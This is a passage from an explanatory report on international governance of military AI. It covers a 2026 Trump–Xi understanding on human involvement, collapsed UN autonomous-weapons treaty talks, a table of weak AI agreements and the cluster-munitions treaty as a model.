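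Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first stated that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said the agreement covered only major operations, which would leave out most drone use. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which was easier to accept because neither country wanted to hand those decisions to a machine.

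Involving a person does not guarantee a careful decision. On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed 168 people, according to Iranian authorities. Wan and colleagues, citing an investigation by *Military Times*, say the likely cause was an AI-driven targeting system with old data that still classified the school as a military site. The people involved deferred to the system and had little time to question it, so a rule that merely required someone to approve the strike would not have helped.

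### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Halfway through the November 2026 review conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

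The UN talks in Geneva on an autonomous weapons treaty failed. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a *Guardian* report, blames Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States. After an all-night session, the conference agreed only to work by consensus on an instrument that may not be binding. Consensus has similarly limited COPUOS to soft law.

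The main agreements on AI more generally are also weak or untested.

| Agreement | What governments accepted | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised serious risks from the most advanced AI | Not binding |
| Council of Europe convention, opened for signature September 2024 | Binding duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to national security |
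| UN Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Cooperation on AI, including a scientific panel | Not binding, and creates no regulator |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | A way to communicate about AI incidents | Few public details |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action | No explanation of how it would work |

None of these limits how powerful an AI system a country may train, and none provides for inspections. Lack of inspections is common in arms control. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 had no oversight. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has no inspectors either, but the superpowers had little reason to break it. Governments have much stronger reasons to keep improving AI.

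Chesterman doubts that governments will create anything stronger without a shock, because AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to frighten them. Chesterman warns that if nothing else restrains AI companies, international institutions that could have helped prevent a first AI emergency may be set up too late to stop even a second.

Wan and colleagues suggest that willing countries stop waiting for consensus on autonomous weapons. Governments frustrated with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, began separate talks on cluster munitions in 2007. They agreed on the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaigners. The resulting treaty has 111 members, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since. Wan and colleagues believe the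 treaty has still damaged the reputation of countries that use them.

A similar treaty could stigmatise some autonomous weapons and restrain the many countries that buy arms from abroad. It would do much less to govern the most advanced AI models, because companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of them.
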